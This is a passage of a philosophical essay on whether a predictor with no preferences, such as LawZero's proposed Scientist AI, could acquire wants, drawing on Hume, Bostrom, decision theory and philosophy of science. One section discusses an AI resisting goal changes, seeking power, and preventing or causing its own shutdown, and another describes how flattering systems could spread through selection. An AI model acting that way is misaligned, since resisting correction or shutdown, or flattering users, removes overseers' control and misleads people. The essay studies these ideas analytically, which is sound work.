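Suppose LawZero trains a predictor that understands a great deal but has no preferences. Consequence-invariant training would help explain how it came to be that way, but something could still change it after training ends.

### Can reasoning produce a want?

Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, which suggests that a mind can't reason its way to its first desire. In *Machine wanting* (2013), the biologist Daniel McShea similarly argues that wants are physical things or events, while a chain of logic contains only propositions, so it can't end in a want. On his view, a machine that did nothing but logic would never want, prefer or care about anything.

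This argument would also rule out acquiring beliefs by reasoning, which people do all the time, because a belief, as a brain state, is physical too. When a forecaster works out that it will rain, the conclusion follows from the premises and the forecaster's brain also changes. Reasoning might cause a want in the same way. McShea's positive proposal is more helpful. McShea thinks that in every goal-directed system, a larger field contains and drives a smaller entity, which can stray and then return, as a bacterium does in a sugar gradient. On this view, a mind would need a new physical structure to acquire its first want, and more inference wouldn't be enough.

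Rationalists think reason can motivate by itself. Immanuel Kant held that recognizing the moral law produces a feeling of respect for it, even in someone with no prior inclination to obey. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that Hume had assumed that reason's only practical task is to find means to our ends. In her view, if there are also rational principles about which ends to have, they will motivate a rational person, just as a valid argument leads a rational person to believe its conclusion.

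Thomas Nagel gives the example of someone who will need to speak Italian in a few weeks, and so has a reason to study now, whatever they currently feel like doing. This reasoning doesn't give an indifferent mind a motive, because such a mind won't want anything in a few weeks either. Nagel also argued that one person's pain gives other people a reason to relieve it, and that argument, if it works, does apply to an indifferent mind. Korsgaard's later work starts from the fact that human beings can't avoid acting and so need principles to act on, but a forecaster that only answers questions may be able to avoid acting.

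### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

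Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on AI alignment, supports this with a story about aliens who offer to pay us for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. It is a factual question which plan yields the most paperclips, so a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer it as well as we could.

A machine that didn't want paperclips could answer the same question, so the story also somewhat supports the idea of understanding without preference. But a mind with no goals can't use them to choose what to investigate, whereas a paperclip maximizer will study electromagnetism if that helps it make paperclips.

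In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis, which excludes goals that are unworkably complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong points out that anyone who denies this thesis has to say there is some goal that no efficient real-world system could have, even if a highly motivated society spent a million years trying to build one. Armstrong also acknowledges that the argument assumes the system has goals. As an informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, such as making ice cream whatever happens.

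An indifferent mind fails this test. One can give a utility maximizer a constant utility function as easily as any other, but it won't then steer towards ice cream or anything else. A mind with no ranking doesn't even have a utility function. The orthogonality thesis is therefore about *which* goals an intelligent agent can have. It could be true even if every intelligent mind had to have some goal, just as a person can be born on any day of the year but has to be born on one of them.

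### The realist objection

Moral realists think that some things are objectively good or bad, and some reject the orthogonality thesis for that reason. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, humans and AI have a decent chance of coming to share moral values. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. If this is right, our mind might discover that suffering is bad, much as it might discover that 17 is prime, and begin to prefer less suffering.

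A mind that ranks nothing may not be a "genuine moral agent", so the paper's claim may not apply to it. The paper also notes that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, so understanding a moral law doesn't guarantee obedience. To show that our mind *must* acquire a preference, a realist needs the stronger premise that anyone who understands what is right is motivated to do it. Arbital rejects this premise because a paperclip maximizer could predict everything people say about goodness and still go on making paperclips. The realist can reply that such a machine would know what people say about goodness without understanding goodness itself.

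Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have desires strong enough to override that motivation, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

The first of these defences does not work for a mind without desires. Suppose that knowing suffering is bad produces a very slight motive to prevent it. A paperclip maximizer could know that suffering is bad and still care far more about paperclips. An indifferent mind would have nothing to weigh against the motive, so even a very slight one would decide every choice that affected suffering. The realist objection is therefore more serious for a mind with no goals than for one with bad goals.

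The second defence is still available, and Bostrom illustrates it with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he knows how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. An indifferent mind treats everyone's pain, on every day, the way this man treats his own on Tuesdays. Even if that is a failure of reason, the mind could still forecast just as well.

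Real cases don't settle the dispute. People sometimes change what they want after hearing a moral argument, but those people already cared about other things.

### Three contracts and a greedy dean

The idea that preferences must be coherent poses a different threat. Decision theorists often argue that certain patterns of preferences are irrational because they would let other people exploit anyone who had them. If having no preferences were irrational for the same reason, a mind that noticed this might have to form some.

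Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a professor choosing among three contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers contract A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

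A professor who knew what was coming would take C and then stop, so Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for $20 and end the matter. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B. If the professor refuses that too, they can choose between A and C at no charge, and they would take C. Refusing B therefore means getting C, so the professor would accept B. The first choice is then between keeping A for $20 and ending up with B, and the professor prefers A even at that price. The professor pays to keep a contract that was free, partly because they foresee the later offers.

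If the professor is indifferent among all the contracts and doesn't care about money, every outcome has the same utility, say 5. The professor might hand over $60, but would still start with 5 and end with 5. A money pump has to leave its victim with something the victim likes less than what they could have kept. A mind without preferences doesn't like anything less than anything else, whether its options tie or it never compares them, so it could lose everything it owns without making a mistake by its own standards.

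### The egg and the wedding album

Incomplete preferences are more controversial. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, where you don't prefer either. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. If you still have no preference, your preferences have a gap, even though you prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

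Gaps in your preferences seem to allow a money pump. You start with the egg and the dollar, swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg without the dollar. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but you have lost a dollar. Gustafsson grants that nothing forces you to make the second swap, and so designs a longer series of offers that does force a loss, given several further assumptions. One is that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, so the egg and the dollar no longer matter once you have given them up. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences.

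Thornley suggests avoiding the loss with a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, you would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Given some assumptions, the policy never makes you act against a preference. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen turns a similar idea into a formal rule and proves that an agent following it avoids such losses, even under uncertainty.

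The two sides disagree about whether a rejected option should still matter. Thornley has the better argument for predicting what real systems will do, because a designer can easily give a system a memory of what it has turned down. Whether that memory should influence an ideally rational person is harder to say. Many theorists agree with Thornley that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage, Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among them, and Bradley (2015) takes the same view in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that tests like the extra dollar need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

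But *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that someone with preference gaps over a rich enough range of options must violate one of two attractive principles. Under Independence, if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble on X to the same gamble on Y. Under Negative Dominance, you prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

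John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps in a mind's preferences will tend to close. They imagine choosing a pizza together, where either can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy last and Lorell ranks it first. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, because Wentworth vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they start with anchovy, Lorell vetoes a swap to pepperoni. But if each agrees in advance to give up a veto with some probability, the right probabilities will give them pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before. Both prefer this, and the pair now act more like one agent with a complete ranking.

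In a comment on *Why not subagents*, Thornley replies that it considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Petersen adds that an agent can keep making choices while its preferences stay incomplete. A hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water might set off towards the hay. We can then predict that it will end up at the hay, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay to water.

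All these arguments require at least one strict preference. If neither Wentworth nor Lorell preferred any topping to any other, no agreement could improve their pizza. The conflict between Independence and Negative Dominance also disappears, because someone with no preferences satisfies both. So coherence gives a mind with no preferences no reason to acquire one. But if Wentworth and Lorell are right, a mind that acquired a preference for pepperoni over mushroom might do better by ranking anchovy too.

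### Gandhi and the pill

In a thought experiment on Arbital, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die, and he can foresee what he would do after taking it. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. For much the same reason, it should usually try to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

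This reasoning assumes that the mind already has a goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines another argument with that assumption, that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power. A mind without goals has no reason to seek power, to survive, or to look for a goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a related theorem of Thornley's about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. Under its assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the switch will prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause someone to press it. A mind with no preferences has no reason to do either.

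A mind without preferences has no reason to refuse a pill that would make it want paperclips. If it settles ties by tossing a coin, it will take about half the pills people offer it. But once it wants paperclips, it will refuse the antidote, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. So it can gain a goal much more easily than it can lose one. If a mind without preferences has a 1 percent chance each year of acquiring a permanent goal through accident or tampering, the chance that it still has none after 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

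If a mind used to rank all its options equally, transitivity makes one new preference bring others with it, including one about being switched off, as in the example of the umbrella and the bus. This doesn't happen if the mind never compared its options, so having no ranking is the safer starting point, unless Wentworth and Lorell are right that gaps in a mind's preferences tend to get filled.

Gandhi's values are like a marble in a bowl, which rolls back when something disturbs it. A mind without preferences is like a marble on a flat table, which may stay where it is for a long time, but only if nothing knocks it or someone protects it. For a machine, engineers might provide this protection by locking the network's settings after training, regularly comparing them with a stored copy, and restoring the copy if anything has changed. This could work very well, and the mind wouldn't resist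 it. But the protection will last only as long as the engineers *want* the mind to remain without preferences and are competent enough to maintain it.

A living mind needs more than protection. If the Zen monk is completely indifferent, he has no reason to eat. Unless habit or reflex makes him eat anyway, he will survive only while other people feed him.

### Selection for systems that act

Even if a mind without preferences never changed, other kinds of mind might replace it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the orthogonality thesis because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The mice without dopamine, for example, starved unless someone force-fed them, so natural selection would have eliminated them in a single generation.

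This is strong evidence about animals, but machines don't have to find their own food or reproduce. People print new copies of an accurate tide table every year, even though it takes no actions. As long as users choose forecasters for their accuracy, a forecaster can spread without wanting to.

Many customers, however, would rather have a job done than receive a forecast. A shopkeeper can buy a prediction of next week's demand for umbrellas and decide how many to order, or buy a system that places the order. The second option saves work, especially when there are too many decisions for one person to make. Markets therefore probably favour systems that act, except where someone has to answer for the decision, as a doctor or a judge does. But a forecaster with a simple ordering program attached would meet the shopkeeper's need without the forecaster itself having preferences.

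Selection can also favour action when nobody intends it to. Suppose one system in 1,000 is copied 10 percent more often than the rest because of how it behaves, perhaps because it flatters its users, and its copies behave the same way. If nobody removes these systems, they will be the majority after 73 rounds of copying.

### Laplace's demon and its assistant

The ordering program raises the question of whether connecting a predictor to a decision-making system changes the predictor. Armstrong describes an extreme case, based on the all-knowing calculator imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. A supercomputer outside the universe computes future events. Inside the universe, an obedient agent with a measurable goal acts on the supercomputer's advice. Armstrong says the two together would be an "ultimate agent".

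Adding this assistant could leave the supercomputer's states exactly as they were. The supercomputer answers questions about what would happen under various conditions, and the goal belongs to the assistant. The same is true of the shopkeeper's forecaster. If it gives a 0.7 chance of rain, and the ordering program buys more umbrellas whenever the chance exceeds 0.5, the combined system ranks a full shelf above an empty one on wet days. The forecast would still be 0.7 if someone disconnected the program. In these cases, the connection creates a larger agent without changing the predictor.

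Elliott's robot, Robo, is harder to classify, because its compartments for beliefs ("bel") and desires ("des") are in the same head. If someone fills the empty "des" compartment, it seems natural to say that Robo now wants things, rather than that it has become part of something larger. Yet the "bel" compartment has changed no more than the supercomputer did. Whether the mind has acquired preferences depends on whether we count the new part as belonging to it. The distinction matters less to people affected by the whole system, because that system pursues a goal either way.

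The predictor changes if the decisions affect what it learns. The ordering program might generate sales records that improve the forecaster's model of demand, just as rats that kept reaching the goal box learned more about the route to it. That adds knowledge but not a preference. But if the shopkeeper's engineers also adjust the forecaster's settings to increase profits, its forecasts may drift towards whatever numbers sell the most umbrellas.

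## What could such a mind understand, and what would it miss?

Philosophers have long hoped that people could know the world in a disinterested way, and LawZero's Scientist AI is a recent version of that ideal. But most of the philosophers who described a disinterested knower still gave it some desires.

### Gods, storms and a tree

Aristotle claims in the *Metaphysics* that all people by nature desire to know. His evidence is that we enjoy our senses, especially sight, even when we aren't going to do anything with what we see. Book XII describes a god who only contemplates. The *Nicomachean Ethics* supports this idea by elimination. The gods would look absurd making contracts, returning deposits or facing dangers, and if they neither act nor make anything, only contemplation is left.

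Aristotle's god has no plans for the world, but it does rank what it could think about. Aristotle holds that contemplation is the best and most pleasant activity, and that the god thinks only about what is most precious, since some things are better not seen. The god therefore thinks about thinking. On the plainest reading, it would know nothing about rain, because it prefers worthier objects.

In *Political Treatise*, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Spinoza explains that he took care not to laugh at human actions, mourn them or curse them, but only to understand them. He treats hate, anger and envy as properties of human nature, just as heat, cold and storms are properties of the air. But he too has an ultimate ranking, with understanding at the top. He says the mind rejoices in contemplating these passions truly. In a passage collected in *Spinoza on the Right Way to Live*, he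 writes that he strives to know the mind's union with the whole of nature, and will reject anything in the sciences that doesn't serve this end.

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer came closer to describing a mind that wants nothing. He thought knowledge normally serves the will, his name for the striving behind everything we do. We notice where things are, when they happen and what causes them because these relations determine how things affect us. But someone looking at a tree or a cliff may become so absorbed that they forget themselves and their aims. Schopenhauer called a person in this state a "pure, will-less, painless, timeless subject of knowledge".

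They have also stopped asking where, when and why. Schopenhauer accepts this and leaves causes to the sciences, which he thinks still serve the will. But a person who considered only what the tree is couldn't explain its shape or work out what a drought would do to it, so they wouldn't understand it in the sense meant here. Schopenhauer gives little reason to think that a mind without wants must lose its knowledge of causes. Causes matter to us because we want things, but a falling barometer is a sign of rain whether or not anyone cares about the weather.

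Schopenhauer, in *On the Pure Subject of Cognition*, makes the more modest claim that we see other things more objectively the less we are aware of ourselves. This is plausible for people, whose hopes and fears often distort what they see. But it concerns people who stop wanting things only for a while.

### Nietzsche's eye

In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche quoted Schopenhauer's phrase and called it a dangerous fiction. He thought it required us to imagine an eye that looks in no direction. In his view, all knowledge is from a perspective, and we see anything in particular only because of our interests and emotions. He concluded that we become more objective about a thing by viewing it through more emotions, and that removing the will would castrate the intellect.

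Nietzsche is right that every knower has a limited perspective. A weather station in a valley measures pressure but not pollen, and only in that valley. But its perspective comes from its location and instruments, not from any desires.

His claim about emotions is harder to dismiss, and psychologists have tested something similar. In 1978, Richard Anderson and James Pichert reported an experiment in which people read a story about two boys in a house, some imagining they were a burglar and others a home buyer. After writing down what they remembered, some switched roles and tried again. Without rereading the story, they recalled details that mattered to the new role and that they had left out the first time.

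So considering a thing from several points of view can reveal more of it. The readers weren't burglars, but they adopted a burglar's interests when the researchers asked them to, which suggests that a mind could use interests it doesn't have. Since the readers had ordinary human motives, the experiment can't show that a mind with no interests at all could do this. Such a mind would also need to learn what burglars look for, which it could do only if somebody had wanted to burgle houses.

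### Lethal drugs and belt buckles

Even if a mind can see the world without wanting anything, it might need value judgments to form a theory. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found the usual arguments for this too weak. Those arguments relied on the fact that people decide to have a science, choose its problems and bring their own biases to it, but critics could reply that none of this is part of scientific method.

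Rudner argues that the scientific method itself requires judging how bad a mistake would be. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely proves one, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that it is probable enough. Because a mistake about poison is worse than a mistake about belt buckles, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of buckles has no defects.

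To put numbers on this, let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, L the loss from accepting it if it is false, and K the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × L is less than p × K, which means:

p > L / (L + K)

Suppose that throwing away a good batch costs 1, shipping bad buckles costs 4, and selling a lethal drug costs 999. If each batch has a 0.95 chance of being good, the calculation gives:

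| | Probability needed | Expected loss from accepting | Expected loss from rejecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckles | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | Accept |
| Drug | 0.999 | 49.95 | 0.95 | Reject |

Rudner adds a case with far higher stakes. He wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists insisted on being, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

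If a mind is indifferent among all outcomes, it has no reason to avoid accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, so accepting and rejecting are equally good whatever the evidence. A mind with no ranking can't compare the two at all. So if having a theory means accepting hypotheses, and Rudner is right that accepting one requires judging how bad a mistake would be, a mind without preferences can't have a theory.

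### Vaccines for children and monkeys

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses without accepting any, and leave the decisions to other people.

His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus, which doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys. Suppose a doctor needs a probability of at least 0.999 before using it, a vet needs only 0.9, and the evidence supports 0.97. Accepting the hypothesis would be wrong for the doctor, and rejecting it would be wrong for the vet. If the scientist reports 0.97 instead, both can make the right choice. The problem is worse for scientific laws, because people use them in a huge variety of decisions with different consequences.

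On Jeffrey's view, a mind without preferences could do a scientist's job. It would provide the probability, 0.97, and leave the doctor and the vet to judge how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that the probability is 0.97 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.97, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis or any other.

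Jeffrey's answer is defensible, because having a credence is different from accepting a claim about it, just as being tall is different from accepting a claim about one's height. If every credence required the mind to accept that the credence was right, the mind would first have to judge that claim probable enough. That judgment would involve another credence, which would require accepting another claim, and so on forever.

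Rudner's point is more persuasive when someone has to calculate the probability. A statistician who gets 0.97 may have made a mistake, and needs to decide when to stop checking. A fixed rule, such as doing every calculation twice, could settle this, but whoever chose the rule probably considered how bad a mistake would be.

Jeffrey admits that his view has serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It also doesn't resemble science as we usually think of it, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them probabilities.

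### Doubtful slides and rounded numbers

Philosophers once tried to protect science by allowing values to influence how scientists discover ideas but not how they justify them. This defence faced problems because values also enter into justification, as Douglas describes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. In earlier work, Douglas discussed pathologists who reached different verdicts about tumours after examining the same slides of rat livers from a study of the toxic chemical dioxin. When a slide is unclear, calling it a tumour errs on the side of public health, while calling it harmless errs in favour of industry. The verdict then enters the data as an observation, before anyone calculates the probability that dioxin causes cancer.

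Jeffrey's remedy applies here too. If ten slides each have a 0.6 chance of showing a tumour, a pathologist who calls every one a tumour reports ten. A mind that keeps the probabilities expects six, and knows that the number could be higher or lower. But keeping every doubt can take a lot of computation. If ten yes-or-no doubts all affect one another, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to consider, and with a hundred there are about 10^30. A finite mind must sometimes treat doubtful matters as settled, and which matters are best treated this way depends on what the results are for.

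In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalizing his assumption about how scientists must report their results. Climate scientists, for example, often use "likely" for any probability of at least 66 percent. An adviser who is roughly two-thirds sure of a flood must choose between "likely" and a weaker term. If the government will build defences only when it reads "likely", the choice depends on whether unnecessary defences would be worse than an unexpected flood.

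Steele also appeals to the difference between private and public decisions. This helps Rudner, since even if someone can have a credence without deciding anything, telling the government about it is a decision. But it may still be possible for a mind without preferences to have the credence and for somebody else to decide how to report it.

### Why it rained here

Understanding requires explanations as well as probabilities, and which explanation we give seems to depend on what we want to know. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question contrasts what happened with some alternative. Suppose someone asks why it rained here on Tuesday. If they mean here rather than in the next valley, the answer may be the hills. If they mean Tuesday rather than Monday, a front may have arrived that day. If they mean rain rather than snow, the air may have been too warm.

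Context also affects which kinds of cause count as relevant. In an example van Fraassen borrowed from Norwood Russell Hanson, a doctor explains a road death by the bleeding, a lawyer by the driver's negligence, and a carriage-builder by the brakes. Van Fraassen concluded that explaining is a way of using science to satisfy our desires, and isn't part of pure science.

If he is right, a mind without preferences could know about the hills, the front and the temperature but have no reason to offer one of them as *the* explanation. But once someone has asked why it rained here rather than in the next valley, the shape of the hills, not taste, determines whether the hills are the right answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that there must be some such limit on what counts as relevant. Without one, the positions of the stars could explain why John F. Kennedy died on the day he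 did.

An outside questioner can therefore supply the contrast, but if they choose it badly, even a perfect answer may be useless. Crash investigators who ask only about the driver may never learn that the brakes had a design fault. They could also ask which fact they would most regret not knowing, and the mind could answer using a model of what they care about.

### Simplicity and a diver's tank

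When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Thomas Kuhn counted simplicity among the values that guide such choices, along with accuracy, consistency, scope and fruitfulness. Solomonoff's method gives shorter programs more weight, but a program's length depends on the programming language, so the method may not be as free of values as it appears. Suppose rule A takes 10 bits in one language and rule B takes 15. A then starts with 2^5 = 32 times as much weight as B. If A takes 18 bits in another language and B still takes 15, B starts with 2^3 = 8 times as much weight as A.

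If the two rules predict different observations, enough evidence will usually outweigh this difference. But they might differ only about something nobody will ever observe, such as what would have happened yesterday if the pressure had been higher. Then the choice of language permanently affects how much credence the mind gives to each answer.

Jeffrey notes a similar problem for the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who treated how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis as a matter of logic. Carnap still had to choose a formula for calculating that support, and he called this a practical decision. So a fixed prior (the credences a mind starts with) may reflect somebody's values. But the mind that uses the prior need not have chosen it.

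Some apparent preferences for simplicity may also reflect facts about the world. A forecaster may draw a smooth curve through its pressure readings because air pressure usually changes smoothly, rather than because it finds smooth curves attractive.

A fixed prior helps less in deciding what to leave out of a model. Catherine Elgin emphasizes that scientists understand much of the world through models that aren't strictly true but are "true enough". The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Its error is far below 1 percent for the air in a room, but it overestimates the amount of air in a diver's tank at 300 atmospheres by about a tenth.

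Whether that error is acceptable depends on whether someone is going to breathe the air. If a user told the mind to keep errors below 1 percent, it could choose a model by that rule. But if nobody sets a limit, the mind has no reason of its own to treat one error as negligible and another as serious.

### What people call good

A mind can predict what people will call good without sharing their values, just as the umbrella system can work out which option is better for its owner.

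John McDowell questioned whether an outsider could extend such predictions to new cases. Cruel acts may have nothing in common that we could describe without an idea like cruelty. If so, someone who didn't share our concern about cruelty might memorize many examples and still not know what else to call cruel. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that if the examples had no pattern in common, we couldn't have learned the word from them either. Language models give this reply some support, since they can apply "cruel" sensibly to new stories, although they learned the word from people who cared about cruelty.

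Knowing what people call cruel is also different from grasping that cruelty is a *reason* not to do something. A reason for an action counts in its favour, and a mere disposition to act may not provide one. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers discusses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has an urge to turn on radios but isn't interested in hearing anything. Some philosophers think this urge gives him no good reason to turn them on. Similarly, a machine might recommend aspirin whenever someone reports a headache, yet not represent anything that makes aspirin a good idea.

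A mind with a good model would know much more than that machine. It would know that aspirin relieves headaches and that people want relief. Moral internalists and externalists disagree about whether such a mind could also judge that someone *ought* to provide that relief. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least slightly motivated to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right. A mind without preferences could therefore know that cruelty is wrong if externalists are right, but only that people call it wrong if strict internalists are right.

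Alfred Mele challenges strict internalism with the example of a woman who has helped her sick uncle for years. After her husband and children die in a plane crash, she becomes so depressed that she has no motivation to help him, although she still believes she ought to. Like some of the neurological patients, she seems to have lost her drive without losing her knowledge.

Many internalists therefore defend weaker views. Smith holds that moral judgments motivate people to the extent that they are rational. Others require only that such judgments normally motivate people in the community. On this view, the monk can still judge that cruelty is wrong, because he learned the word "wrong" among people who are motivated by such judgments. It is much less clear whether a predictor that has never been among such people could make that judgment, even if it learned the word from their writing.

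### Pain and philosophical Vulcans

Someone who has never felt pain could learn which nerves carry it and which drugs relieve it, but apparently not what it feels like. Part of that feeling may not depend on having preferences. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage, report feeling pain but don't mind it, and may smile when a doctor pricks them with a pin. If a mind without preferences were conscious, it might feel pain in the same way. It could predict that people will do almost anything to stop severe pain, but it wouldn't know from experience what minding pain that much is like.

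Chalmers imagines conscious beings who never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering, and calls them philosophical Vulcans, after Mr Spock's people in *Star Trek*. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is perhaps halfway to being one. She feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings.

Vulcans have preferences. Chalmers allows that a Vulcan can judge it important to advance science and pursue that goal without enjoying it. Some philosophers object that a desire must involve feeling. Chalmers answers that Vulcans have goals and act on them, as beings with desires do, and that neuroscientists distinguish wanting a thing from liking it.

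Luke Roelofs agrees that motivation without feeling can matter morally. On Roelofs's view, which Chalmers calls motivational sentientism, a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it. Vulcans meet this condition, but a conscious being with no motivations would not.

Chalmers suspects that this view excludes too much. He describes "pure thinkers", who think about mathematics or philosophy but have no senses, feelings or motivation to act. He would regard killing one as a very serious wrong, but isn't sure that a being could think without any desire to think. There might also be a more extreme kind of Weather Watcher that perceives and thinks without feeling or wanting anything.

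| | Conscious | Feels good or bad | Has preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawson's Weather Watcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philosophical Vulcan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pure thinker | Yes | No | None, except perhaps about thinking |
| Ideal disinterested predictor | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Immanuel Kant seems to have thought that a mind could have knowledge without feeling. In a lecture that Chalmers quotes, Kant imagines rational beings who can't feel pleasure or displeasure, and who would "cognize all objects without being moved by them". These beings would be more like the monk than like Vulcans, because they would be indifferent to everything.

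Neither a Vulcan nor a mind without preferences would know suffering first-hand. But the Vulcan knows from its own case what it is to think one thing more important than another. If understanding a reason requires being able to treat something as a reason oneself, a Vulcan could understand reasons, while a mind without preferences could only model how others understand them.

### Abilities without ends

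Some philosophers think of understanding as a set of abilities, which makes it easier to say which parts of it such a mind would still have. According to Alison Hills, someone who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it, put the explanation in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case.

In Rudner's drug example, a mind without preferences could follow and restate an explanation of why people think it would be wrong to sell the lethal batch. It could also work out that the objection would disappear if the factory used the substance only in a sealed machine where it couldn't hurt anyone. But it wouldn't be moved to keep the drug off the market. Hills would count this as an important loss, because she values moral understanding partly for enabling people to do the right thing for the right reasons.

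Elgin connects understanding with being able to use what one knows for cognitive ends, such as drawing inferences and giving explanations. A mind without preferences has no ends of its own, but like the sleeping mechanic, it could have these abilities without using them until something else triggered them.

However, philosophers have often defined an ability as what someone would succeed in doing if they tried, and a mind without preferences might never try to do anything. We can ask what a forecaster would do if someone gave it a question, and we can ask the same about patients with auto-activation deficit who reply when a doctor prompts them. This works less well for the monk, who might know how Everest formed but have no reason to answer. To find out whether he could explain it, we would have to ask what he would say if he cared to reply.
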